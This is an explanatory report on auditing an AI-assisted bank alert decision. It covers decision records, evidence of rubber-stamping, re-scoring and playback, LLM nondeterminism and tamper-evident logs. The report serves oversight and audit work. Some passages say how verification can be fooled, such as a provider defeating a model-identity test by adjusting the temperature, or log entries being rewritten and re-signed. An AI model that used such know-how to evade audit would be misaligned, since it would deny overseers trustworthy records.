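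*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends that the record of a decision include the reviewer's action, the time, a reason code and any later correction. If the analyst edits the summary, the record should keep both versions and the differences between them. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for people working with AI agents, adds a flag that shows whether the person reworded the same decision or substituted another. Without this flag, an analyst who corrected a date and one who changed "dismiss" to "escalate" would leave records with the same structure.

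The record also needs the analyst's name and authority, because a logged click shows that someone confirmed a decision but not whether they had the authority to do so. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, makes a similar point about access to data. An AI assistant may give a correct answer about executive pay to an employee who has no right to see it, and a transcript would not show the problem. The bank should store the analyst's role on 4 March, which alerts that role could close, and whether this alert needed a second signature.

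The analyst should enter the reason before closing the alert, because a reviewer could not tell whether a reason entered later was a rationalisation. One sentence is enough if it refers to something in the case. A reviewer can check "Payments match both February invoices" against the invoices, but has nothing to check "Agree with AI" against, though that entry shows something about how the analyst worked.

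### A proof drill for the March alert

In The Regulatory Review in March 2026, Bouzoukas proposed testing whether such records are usable before anyone challenges a decision. In a *proof drill*, a team from several departments reconstructs one recent case from records within a fixed time. The team produces a short case file that an independent reviewer can follow from beginning to end. A case qualifies if the AI output changed its routing, its priority or another consequential step from what it would have been without AI. The March alert would qualify if the summary led the analyst to close it when it would otherwise have been investigated more fully.

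The case file has four parts. The entries for the bank are invented.

| Part of the file | What it must contain | The bank's entries |
|---|---|---|
| Audit trail | The input, output, action taken and any human edits, all with times | Alert 55213; summary recommending "dismiss", on screen at 10:15; analyst opened 3 of 23 records and closed the alert at 10:21; no edits |
| System in force | The model, instructions and key settings at the time, with approvals for material changes | Casewriter 2.1, prompt version 14 and its approval; grader version 3; pass rule of 2 February, no approval found |
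| Chain of reliance | The main inputs that shaped the outcome and their origins, in a form that a reviewer can verify | Customer profile and two invoices, with hashes and lookup times; score of 0.91; analyst's note from 10:20, "Payments match both February invoices" |
| Accountability and learning | The person responsible for review and escalation, the checks made, monitoring results for the period, and reasons and approvals for later changes | Analyst's name and authority; head of alert review; output check passed; override rate for March; prompt version 15, adopted in June, with reason and approval |

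The missing approval does not prove that anyone did anything wrong. Bouzoukas treats such a gap as a weakness that someone must take responsibility for fixing, and another drill follows. He suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some workflows, and the time allowed depends on the risk. A regulator could request one file during a routine examination without auditing the whole system. The regulator should choose the case, because a firm would probably pick a tidy one.

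None of the four parts explicitly requires a copy of the screen, so the bank could complete the file without establishing that the analyst ever saw the 0.91. Suppose the bank adds the stored screen, which shows "Check passed: 0.91" in green, with no threshold and no mention that the grader does not check for omissions. The reviewer would then know that the analyst had a score but that the bank had not explained its limits.

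### When the figures suggest rubber-stamping

Figures from many cases can reveal a habit that one case file cannot. In 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on PxDx, a system that the US health insurer Cigna used to compare diagnoses with a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for them. When a test or procedure did not match the diagnosis, company doctors signed off on the denial. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 in a month. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them.

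A very short viewing time can rule out a careful review, since nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), ProPublica and the lawyers who later sued Cigna concluded that people could work at that speed only by confirming the algorithm's decisions in bulk. A longer viewing time doesn't prove that the review was careful, because the person may have been doing something else. The bank's analyst, for example, had the summary on screen for six minutes but may have been on the phone for five of them.

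Patients brought a class action against Cigna in California in 2023, and their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company let its doctors sign denials in batches. Cigna's motion to dismiss, quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*, said that the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx worked and when the company used it. A federal court allowed the case to proceed on 31 March 2025, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025). The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed on 24 August, says that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that a second class action over PxDx was under way in Connecticut. The parties proposed to file arguments between October 2026 and March 2027 on whether the California case could go ahead as a class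 action. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

The bank can look for similar patterns itself. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing how often reviewers override a system with how often the system is wrong. The bank's system disagreed with the experts on 4 percent of the test alerts. If analysts handled 2,000 similar alerts in March and overrode none of the recommendations, they may have accepted about 80 that the experts would have rejected. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that a high override rate is not necessarily good either. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* distinguishes errors that reviewers correct, errors they accept, correct outputs they change unnecessarily, and unclear cases they escalate. To count these, the bank would need experts to re-examine a sample of alerts,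 or it could plant summaries with known errors.

Such tests are more informative than asking analysts whether the summaries help. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for language-model applications, warns that reviewers tend to start approving outputs without really checking them when they have too much to do or the output is fluent enough. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), three analysts used AI-written narratives for a month in live anti-money-laundering work and said the narratives reduced the mental effort of sorting alerts. This could be because they understood the alerts faster or because they checked them less.

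### Surveillance, defensive notes and what the log cannot reach

Analysts have good reason to be wary of these records. A log that could clear an analyst in a review could also let managers rank analysts by speed every month. Cigna's medical directors received monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, and ProPublica used the same scorecards to show how little time the doctors spent. Analysts who expect an auditor to read their notes may also paste in stock phrases, leave out doubts, or escalate harmless alerts to avoid blame. The notes would then look more thorough, but the reviewer would learn less from them.

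But without these records, nobody can check whether human oversight happened. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* argues that declaring oversight does not prove it, and would have auditors examine how often reviewers reject outputs, the reasons they give and how long they spend. Where a law requires human oversight, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems, a regulator needs to be able to tell whether someone reviewed the output or just clicked to approve it. A careful analyst needs the same evidence when someone questions a decision. This strongly supports recording the screen, the records opened, the action, its time, the analyst's authority and a one-sentence reason, but gives little support for recording every mouse movement. The bank could also bar managers from using individual review times to set pay, and accept "I was unsure" as a reason for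 escalating.

Even a much fuller log would not show what the analyst understood. Kamei and colleagues counted how often participants opened the source documents, but they note that a click does not show whether someone read a document carefully, understood it or used it in their answer. They suggest that scrolling, time spent on a passage and eye tracking would reveal more, but a person can look at a sentence for a long time and still misunderstand it. The analyst's written reason is sometimes better evidence of what they understood. If the analyst had written "AI check found no suspicious payments", the reviewer would know that the analyst had misunderstood what the grader tested. "Payments match both February invoices" reveals less, because the analyst could have copied it from the summary.

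## Replaying the evaluation

In November the reviewer has the bank's record and can test it in three ways. Re-scoring the stored summary takes one call to the grader. Playback calls no model, but the bank needs a harness that can serve the saved responses. A rerun of the March alert takes about four calls to the model that wrote the summary and another to the grader, and the reviewer can learn little from a single rerun. Which test to use depends on what is being challenged. Re-scoring tests the verdict, playback tests the process that produced it, and a rerun tests whether the system would do the same again.

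### Re-scoring the stored summary

According to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, Inspect, the evaluation framework described earlier, has a command that re-scores the outputs stored in a log without generating new ones. By default it uses the original scorers, writes a new file and puts the new scores beside the old ones. Users can choose to replace the old scores instead, but they should not do so in a disputed case, because the old score is what the dispute is about.

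Re-scoring also carries a security risk. UK AISI's *inspect score*, the command's reference page, warns users to re-score only logs they trust, because the command runs code named in the log and contacts the model service recorded there. Supplying a different scorer avoids loading the log's task file, but the command still uses the recorded model settings unless the user overrides them. An outside auditor who receives a log from the audited company should therefore run the command on an isolated machine.

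How closely the new result should match depends on the grader. For the system evaluation, a recount of the matching labels should give exactly 480, and any other total means a file, a label or the counting is wrong. The grader for the March summary is a language model, so its score can vary between calls even if nothing has changed.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured this kind of variation in four models small enough to run on one processor. They ran the same questions repeatedly alongside other questions and recorded the probability that the model gave each possible next token. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly moved, while those between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably. They suggest that someone could estimate the effect from the probabilities in a single run. They did not test graders, but a grader that judges a sentence supported with a probability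 close to 1 should nearly always repeat that judgement, while one with a probability nearer the middle may not.

In *DFAH-Bench*, a sequel to his study of financial agents, Khatchadourian (2026) measured how consistently two automatic gates judged whether a banking assistant's next action should go ahead, stop or wait for review. He ran each gate three times on 108 constructed cases. One gate was a general language model that wrote out its decision, and on average 93.1 percent of its verdicts on a case matched its most common verdict for that case. The other, a specialised model that chose from a fixed list, averaged 98.7 percent but broke the written rules more often. When Khatchadourian renamed the identifiers of tool calls and reformatted the data without changing its content, the fixed-list gate changed its decisions more than the other gate did, by 10 percentage points after allowing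 for ordinary variation. The reviewer should therefore send the grader exactly the text it received in March, including the spacing.

One new score is not enough with a grader like this. If the reviewer re-scores the summary ten times and every score falls between 0.89 and 0.92, the pass in March was probably not a fluke. If three of the ten fall below 0.85, the bank has to admit that the same summary could easily have failed. The reviewer should set the number of attempts beforehand and report all of them, for the same reason the bank has to record every attempt in the original check.

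### Playing back the process

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system for running AI agents in which playback is a basic function. Whenever an agent calls a model, ActiveGraph hashes the whole request, including the messages, the model's name and the tool definitions, and saves the response under that hash. During playback the agent's code runs again. When it is about to call a model, ActiveGraph hashes the new request and returns the saved response if the hash matches. It handles tool calls the same way, using the tool's name and a hash of its inputs. Apart from running the code, playback requires only disk space. A demonstration with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls runs offline in under thirty seconds and produces the same log every time, byte for byte.

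ActiveGraph has two playback modes. In permissive mode, a request with no match in the record goes to the live model, which gives a new answer. This suits a developer who has edited one prompt and wants to see the effect, but it could mislead a reviewer because it would mix responses from March with responses from November. Strict mode compares the new events with the recorded ones and raises an error at the first difference, so it is the mode to use when someone challenges the March record.

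Playback also requires the ordinary code between model calls to behave the same way each time. ActiveGraph forbids that code to read the clock, draw its own random numbers or depend on outside data that may change. It does not check this in advance, so code that breaks the rule runs normally the first time and the fault appears only in strict playback. This is a good reason to try strict playback soon after building the system instead of waiting for a dispute.

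Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, give four conditions for a sound playback, which they developed for systems of several cooperating agents:

- the task, starting state, code and settings are the same as in the original run;
- the code between calls always takes the same next step from the same state and inputs;
- the record contains every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run;
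- the software returns a saved response only after checking that the new request has the same content and the same place in the sequence.

Checking the place in the sequence matters when a run sends the same request twice, as the bank's harness did on 4 March when the first call to the grader timed out. SymTrace, the software that Luan and colleagues built, stops at the first mismatch and does not search ahead for a response that fits.

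Playback gives the agent the same information it received in the original run, but doesn't repeat its actions on outside systems. If the bank's AI system had filed a note in the customer's case, playback would return the message "note saved" without creating a note. This is harmless if the whole run comes from the record, but if the reviewer plays back the first half and runs the rest live, a later step may look for the missing note. If the reviewer runs everything live, the system might file a second note or close another alert.

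A successful strict playback shows that the bank's code turns the recorded responses into the recorded summary, score and verdict. It would show, for instance, whether "dismiss" came from the model's text or from a default in the parser. It does not show that the model gave those responses, because four responses invented by someone at the bank would play back just as well.

Playing back only part of a run helps to find out why something happened. Luan and colleagues collected 536 failed runs of agent systems and tried to reproduce each failure. When they reran the whole task, the same failure occurred in 67.97 percent of attempts. When they played back everything before the failing step and ran the rest live, it occurred in 80.78 percent. The difference was 9.80 percentage points when they played back two or three steps and 25.69 points when they played back nine or more. The live part could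 still vary for trivial reasons. For example, Wikipedia replied normally to one original run but refused its replay for sending too many requests. At the bank, a reviewer could play back the March run up to the writing of the summary, add a payment that the lookups had missed, and see whether the model still recommended "dismiss".

### Why the same prompt can give different outputs

A reviewer can't reliably judge a rerun by checking whether its text matches the original, even with the temperature set to zero so that the model always takes its highest-scoring next token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports a test by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 identical requests at that setting produced 80 different outputs.

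Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the cause to rounding. A model computes its scores by adding up long lists of numbers, and a computer keeps only a limited number of digits for each. Suppose it keeps three. Then 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but their totals can still depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

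Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), which runs many calculations at once, and got exactly the same result each time. It found that calculations finishing at unpredictable times, a common explanation for the changing order, are not the cause when a language model generates text.

The order of addition depends on how many other people are using the server. To save time, a server collects several requests into a batch and processes them together. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide long sums into pieces to keep every part of the processor busy, and they divide them differently for different batch sizes. The same request may therefore have its numbers added in a different order at a busy moment than at a quiet one. This process isn't random, but it can look random to a user, who cannot see or control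 the other requests.

These differences are tiny and usually don't change which token has the highest score. Occasionally, two tokens are almost tied and the rounding swaps their order. The model then continues from a different token, and the texts diverge. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, sent 350 prompts to a small Llama model one at a time and then again under load. The two outputs for a prompt typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference almost no tokens matched at the same positions.

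A reviewer who sends the same prompt again is unlikely to get an exact copy of the summary. The bank's server was probably also processing other analysts' alerts at 10:14 on 4 March, so sending the prompt on a quiet evening in November would unintentionally change the batch size. The bank's system also ran at a temperature of 0.2, which deliberately adds randomness, and its requests set no seed.

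Using a different type of GPU makes an output even harder to reproduce, because the GPU may use different kernels and round differently inside its fastest circuits. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three models at temperature zero on three generations of Nvidia GPU. Depending on the model and the test, between 31 and 100 percent of questions received a different text on at least one of the GPUs. The model's scores for the top two tokens were within 0.1 of each other at about 1 percent of positions, and changing the GPU typically shifted the gap between them by 0.063. A long answer therefore has many positions where a change of GPU could change which token is chosen.

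Differences can come from the prompt as well as from arithmetic. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard prompt template for one of their models inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the model received a slightly different prompt, and this alone changed up to 37.60 percent of outputs. Anyone who had not read the full prompt could have blamed the hardware. The bank's reviewer should resend the final text of the March prompt, including the March date, rather than rebuild it from the template.

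### Making reruns exact

Thinking Machines Lab solves this by rewriting the kernels so that they add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Such kernels are called *batch-invariant*. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, adopted them the same month. With these kernels, the same request gives the same output as long as the model, program and type of GPU stay the same.

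The kernels are slower because they cannot always divide the work in the most efficient way. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's exact mode processed 24 to 36 percent fewer tokens per second on large jobs. This mode can also slow down requests from people who do not need it. With eleven requests in a batch, the server produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode, but only 415 when one request needed an exact output, because the whole batch then had to use the slower kernels.

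LLM-42, which Gond and colleagues developed at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, avoids most of this slowdown by checking tokens after generating them in the ordinary fast way. It passes the latest few dozen tokens back through the model in a batch of fixed size, so that the order of addition is always the same. If this second pass gives the same tokens, LLM-42 releases them to the user. If not, it keeps those before the first difference, takes the next token from the second pass and continues from there. It checks only requests that require exact output. In the test with eleven requests, the server produced 911 tokens per second. If every request requires exact output, LLM-42 has to regenerate some tokens, up to 11 percent in the tests, which used one small model.

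Neither method guarantees the same output on a different type of GPU, which is a problem for an auditor with different machines or a bank that has replaced its servers. ReproFuse, the system that Cooper and colleagues built, covers the layers that do most of a model's arithmetic. The order in which it adds numbers depends only on the shape of the calculation, and it uses only operations whose results are defined to the last digit by the standard for computer arithmetic. Those layers gave identical results on all three generations of GPU. In eleven of the twelve combinations of model and test, the texts were identical too. In the twelfth, the answer to one question differed because of the attention layers, which ReproFuse does not cover. ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, an earlier method that uses more digits without fixing the order, but it still loses speed because it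 cannot use the GPU's fastest circuits for the layers it covers.

All these remedies have to be in place when the system produces the original output. If the bank switches on an exact mode in November, its November reruns will match one another, but they may not match a summary that an ordinary server produced in March. For a bank that expects challenges, LLM-42's approach looks the most practical, because the bank can require exactness only for the alerts that matter. The bank would also have to keep a GPU of the same type.

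### Checking a text without an exact match

The reviewer may want to know whether the model named in the record wrote the March summary. An exact rerun would settle this. If one isn't available, the reviewer can use a statistical test from Karvonen and colleagues that tolerates rounding differences.

In the test, called Token-DiFR, the verifier gives a trusted copy of the model the original prompt and the recorded output. The model scores the possible tokens at every position in one pass, which is faster than generating the text again. At temperatures above zero, most serving software picks each token by adding random numbers to the scores and taking the highest total. With the original seed, the verifier can add the same random numbers and see which token the trusted copy would have picked. Over 98 percent of tokens match in honest runs. Where they differ, Token-DiFR measures how far the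 recorded token's total fell below the highest. The verifier averages these gaps and compares the result with the range from honest runs on acceptable machines.

Within 300 tokens, the test almost perfectly detected a provider secretly using a heavily compressed version of the model. It needed about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens for milder compression that affected only the model's working memory. The test loses some power when the honest runs come from a mixture of GPUs. In that case, for one of the three models, Karvonen and colleagues could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 from the average gap, although giving more weight to rare large gaps helped. A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations and can detect heavy compression from two tokens, but the provider has to save the fingerprints while the model is generating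 text.

Although the bank saved no fingerprints and set no seed, it could still measure how probable the March text is under its stored copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that detecting changes such as compression this way takes five to ten times as many tokens, and they show that a dishonest provider can defeat the test by adjusting the temperature. One summary of at most 800 tokens might reveal a completely different model but not a subtle change. The bank could combine several hundred summaries from the same week, but this would test the system in use that week and provide less evidence about the summary on alert 55213.

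### Models that have changed or disappeared

The bank runs its summary-writing model on its own servers and can keep the weights. But many organisations rent models over the internet, and a vendor can change or withdraw one at any time, as Hatta (2026) points out in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*. The model's name may stay the same after a change, and the vendor may not know the change has happened. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. The fault stopped the model from choosing its most likely tokens, so some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

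If a rerun on a rented model gives a different result months later, the reviewer cannot tell whether the old model was unstable or the vendor has replaced it. Playback still works after a model is gone, because it needs only the saved responses. Re-scoring needs the grader, or a substitute if the grader is gone. The reviewer should first test the substitute on a few hundred other summaries that the old grader scored in March. If it scores them 0.05 lower on average, a score of 0.86 for the disputed summary is consistent with the old 0.91. The substitute's score is new evidence about the summary, but it cannot confirm or refute what the old grader returned.

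### Comparing several reruns

The customer's records may have changed since March, so the reviewer has to decide what to hold fixed before rerunning the alert. Khatchadourian therefore distinguishes live reruns, which call the tools again, from controlled reruns, which use frozen data. For the March decision, the reviewer needs a controlled rerun with the 23 stored records. The system may try to look up a record that it did not use in March, so the reviewer also needs a rule for records missing from the stored set, such as restoring the database as it was on 4 March.

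Khatchadourian defines two measures for comparing the results. *Decision agreement* is the share of runs that give the most common decision. *Path agreement* is the share that follow the most common path, or sequence of tool calls. In one of his cases, an agent ran three times and decided "escalate" each time, but no two runs used the same tools in the same order, so decision agreement was 3/3 and path agreement was 1/3. A path can include only the tools' names or also their inputs and results, and the more it includes, the fewer paths will match.

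People also report *unanimity*, the share of cases in which every run gave the same decision. This figure depends heavily on the number of runs. Khatchadourian takes a system that gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, independently each time. Three runs agree if all give the first answer or all give the second:

0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.729 + 0.001 = 0.73

With eight runs, the probability is 0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸, or about 0.43. A vendor who used three runs could therefore advertise 73 percent unanimity, while a more careful vendor who used eight could advertise only 43 percent for the same system. Decision agreement hardly changes, averaging 0.91 with three runs and 0.90 with eight. For a single case, a few matching reruns are weak evidence, because a system that chose between "dismiss" and "escalate" by tossing a coin would give the same answer three times in a row a quarter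 of the time.

On 23 July 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 synthetic cases. Half were transaction alerts and half were errors in financial data. He excluded cases with unusable records, which left 190 of the 200 groups of three runs.

| Agreement across three runs | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Path: tool names in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
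| Path: names, inputs and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Even when all three decisions matched, the full path varied in about two-thirds of cases. Some of this variation is harmless. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and decided to escalate in every run, but worded its reason differently each time. The strict measure counts that as a different path, though a reviewer would ignore it. A reviewer would care that one run also worded a search for earlier fixes differently and found nothing, while the other two found an entry covering 50 similar cases.

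How often runs follow the same path depends on how much freedom the system has. Two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5, did a task in which every case needed the same four lookups. In every case with usable records, both models repeated the decision, the text and the full path exactly across eight runs. A bank that wants repeatable investigations could fix the list of lookups, but the system could then no longer follow unexpected leads.

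Averages can hide important cases. An older model, Qwen 2.5 7B, averaged 99.625 percent for both decision and path agreement. In one case, it decided to correct the data automatically in all eight runs, but in one run it never called the tool that makes the correction. In another case, one of the eight decisions differed although the path did not, so the two differences offset each other in the averages. Measuring agreement also doesn't detect gaps that every run shares, since records with the same calls deleted from each still agree perfectly.

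A reviewer can learn little about the original run from a rerun that comes out differently. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful agent runs three times each at temperature zero, and 85 of the 162 new attempts failed. A matching answer can also mislead. In one task, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. On a rerun, they gave the accepted answer, 30 percent, but acknowledged that they had relied on general patterns because they could not find the weather records. The reviewer should therefore compare what the AI looked up in each rerun, not just whether the rerun ended in "dismiss".

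Comparing long texts is harder than comparing labels because it takes judgement, and many people give the job to another model. When Luan and colleagues checked 72 such judgements by hand, they confirmed five errors and could not settle three more. In all five, the model had failed to detect that a rerun reproduced the original failure. A model that compares the new summaries with the old one may likewise report differences that a person would dismiss.

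### Choosing a replay for the March alert

The reviewer should start with the specific doubt someone has raised. If the doubt is about the score, re-scoring resolves it with a few grader calls. Reruns are worth doing when the doubt is about the system's reliability on alerts like this one.

| Challenge | What to do | What a mismatch means | What it does not mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did this summary deserve a pass under the bank's rule? | Re-score the stored summary several times with the same grader | The pass depended on chance, or the grader, its input or the record has changed | That someone invented the score of 0.91, or that closing the alert was wrong |
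| Did the system agree with the experts on 480 of 500 alerts? | Re-score the stored answers by counting again | A file, a label or the original count is wrong | That the system has become less accurate |
| Did the bank's software handle the model's responses correctly? | Strict playback from the alert to the verdict | The code, the settings or the record differs from March, starting at the first mismatch | That the model would now answer differently, since playback never calls it |
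| Would the system recommend "dismiss" again? | Several controlled reruns with the stored bank records | The recommendation was not stable for this alert, provided that the model and settings are the same | That the March summary was false, or that the analyst saw a different one |
| Did the model named in the record write this summary? | Score the stored text with the saved weights and compare it with honest runs | Another model, setting or serving program may have produced the text | That anyone cheated, since a software fault or unfamiliar hardware can have the same effect |
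| Would the bank decide differently with what it knows now? | Live rerun with current records | New data, a changed system or ordinary variation has altered the result | That the decision was unreasonable on 4 March |

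## Protecting the record against alteration and omission

Re-scoring, playback and reruns all start from the stored record, so they are only as trustworthy as that record. Between March and November, someone at the bank could have changed a score, deleted a failed check or written the whole entry after the reviewer's question arrived. The bank can guard against this with a series of protections, each covering a weakness in the one before. These protect only what the bank wrote down, so if the harness recorded something false on 4 March or left something out, the reviewer needs a second record from another source to detect it.

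### From a hash to an outside checkpoint

The bank already stores a hash of the March summary. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, nobody knows a practical way to produce a second text with the same hash, so a match in November is good evidence that the summary is unchanged. But anyone can compute a hash, so if the bank keeps the summary and its hash in one database, a person with write access can replace both without causing a mismatch.

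A hash chain makes this harder because each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it. Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so suppose the bank uses a three-digit toy version. It multiplies an entry's score in hundredths by 7, adds three times the previous entry's hash, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry uses 0 in place of a previous hash. Record 0187 belongs to the disputed alert, and record 0186 is a failed check on a different alert.

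| Record | Score | Previous hash | Calculation | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0185 | 0.93 | 0 | 7 × 93 + 3 × 0 = 651 | 651 |
| 0186 | 0.79 | 651 | 7 × 79 + 3 × 651 = 2,506 | 506 |
| 0187 | 0.91 | 506 | 7 × 91 + 3 × 506 = 2,155 | 155 |

Suppose someone changes the 0.79 to 0.89, which turns the failure into a pass. The calculation for record 0186 becomes 7 × 89 + 3 × 651 = 2,576, so the record's hash is now 576. Record 0187 still contains the old hash, 506, so verification fails at that link.

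The same person can repair the link by writing 576 into record 0187 and recomputing its hash, which comes to 365. All three entries then verify. A computer can do this quickly even for a very long chain, so a chain alone gives no protection against someone who can rewrite all of it. The only trace of the original would be the old final hash, 155, if somebody else had kept a copy.

Digital signatures expose changes made by anyone who lacks the signing key. The bank uses a private key to compute a signature from each entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An intruder could still change 0.79 to 0.89 but could not sign the new entries. Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, gives a similar test case for a proposed record format. Replacing the name "alice" with "mallory" in the first of two linked entries makes the signature check fail on that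 entry and breaks the link from the next. But the bank can sign any entry it likes, including all three rewritten entries, and so can anyone who steals its key.

The reviewer must also get the public key from somewhere other than the record. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, warns that a forger can put their own public key in the record, and the forged signature will then verify. Farley considers this worse than no signature because it gives the reviewer false confidence.

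Neither the chain nor the signature proves the date. The time in the record, 10:14, comes from the bank's own clock, and the bank could write an entry in November, date it 4 March and sign it. A trusted timestamp prevents this backdating. Under the RFC 3161 standard, the bank sends a hash of the entry to an outside service, which signs it together with the current time. The reviewer then knows that the entry existed by that time, but it could have been false from the start. The bank could also have obtained timestamps for two versions in March, one with 0.79 and one with 0.89, and kept whichever it preferred.

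A checkpoint states the number of entries in the chain and the final hash, here 3 and 155. The bank commits itself to that version by giving the checkpoint to an outside witness, such as its auditor. The rewritten chain ends in 365, so it doesn't match the checkpoint. A checkpoint also exposes a deletion that checking the chain alone would miss. If the bank removes the latest entry, record 0187, the two remaining entries still verify, and Farley points out that the latest entry is usually the one an operator would most like to hide. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a software developer's post on a European Commission community site, recommends numbering the entries and adding an end marker, so that a log with entries 0 and 2 visibly lacks entry 1. This would catch accidental losses, but whoever holds the signing key can renumber the entries and sign a new end marker.

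The checkpoint has to be stored where the bank cannot change it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise points out that even if a log allows only additions, a reader still has to trust the operator if the operator runs the log. Even then, if the bank sends a checkpoint only at midnight each day, someone could rewrite the 10:14 entry that afternoon, before any checkpoint covers it.

A dishonest bank might also keep two chains and give a different checkpoint to each of two witnesses. Each witness would see a consistent history, and they would discover the fraud only by comparing their checkpoints. Publishing all checkpoints in one public log makes the comparison easier. Certificate Transparency does this for the certificates that identify websites.

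### AIREP's three assurance levels

AIREP, the experimental protocol for recording individual AI decisions, groups these protections into three levels. The person checking a record determines its level from their own list of trusted keys and witnesses, so stating a higher level in the record does not raise it.

The lowest level, AIREP-Core, requires a valid structure and consistent hashes. The rewritten toy chain would satisfy the hash requirement. Abak acknowledges that a forger can make an entirely new chain that passes at this level.

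AIREP-Authenticated also requires a signature from a key that the checker already accepts as the producer's and that nobody has revoked. If someone steals the bank's March key and the bank revokes it in June, every record signed with that key falls back to Core. This includes the genuine records from March, because the thief could have signed a new record and dated it to March too. Only independent proof of time could show that a record predates the theft, and the definition of this level does not include such proof. The bank therefore has good reason to obtain outside timestamps in March, even if its key seems safe.

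AIREP-Witnessed also requires an independent witness to have signed a statement of the chain's identity, its length, the number and hash of its last entry, and the time. Abak counts a witness as independent only if the witness and the producer have different accepted identities and use different keys, and the checker has explicitly decided to treat them as independent. Different keys alone are not enough because one person can hold several. If the checker lacks information needed for a test, such as the list of revoked keys, AIREP marks the result "withheld" so the reviewer can tell an incomplete check from a failed one. The record stays at the level it has already reached.

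None of the levels shows that the record is true. Abak's rule is that a valid signature does not make a producer honest, since anyone with the key can sign a false report. If the grader had returned 0.79 and the harness had written 0.91, record 0187 could still have reached the Witnessed level that day, because the witness would have vouched for the chain and would have had no information about the grader.

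AIREP also keeps separate records of a decision, the instruction that follows, the action taken and its observed effect, so a signed decision to close alert 55213 is not evidence that the alert was closed. The protocol needs more outside testing. A checking program written by an independent developer gave the expected result in 17 of 18 cases, but nobody outside the project has yet tested a producer and a checker of the same version together.

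### Competing drafts for signed receipts

Several people have proposed formats for signed records of AI actions, usually called receipts, to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Sahu lists seven drafts besides Sahu's own. These are individual drafts, not standards, and the IETF has not endorsed them, so a supplier that cites one as an "IETF standard" is overstating its status. Each version expires after six months at most. The April version of *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) expired on 15 October 2026. Farley's and Sahu's current versions expire in early 2027, as does *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026).

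The drafts differ in how much they rely on outsiders. Sahu requires no outside service, so that an auditor can check receipts without a network. As a result, the basic format cannot reveal missing entries at the end of a chain, and Sahu says that anyone who needs to detect them must add an outside checkpoint. Toraman and Emirdag build on SCITT, an IETF design in which an outside service registers signed statements, and Emirdag gives this job to an independent "evidence custodian". Emirdag's arrangement would suit the bank better, because its reviewer may have to judge the bank's own conduct.

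Sahu hashes the previous entry exactly as the system sent it, while Farley first converts it to a standard layout, so a checker built for one format would report broken links in an unaltered chain from the other. Receipts also have to remain convincing for years, but both formats require support for Ed25519, a type of signature that a large quantum computer could break. Farley recommends a quantum-resistant alternative for new systems and expects the hashes to withstand quantum attack.

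A receipt cannot replace the full record, because Farley forbids raw prompts and tool inputs in receipts, and Sahu advises using hashes instead of content.

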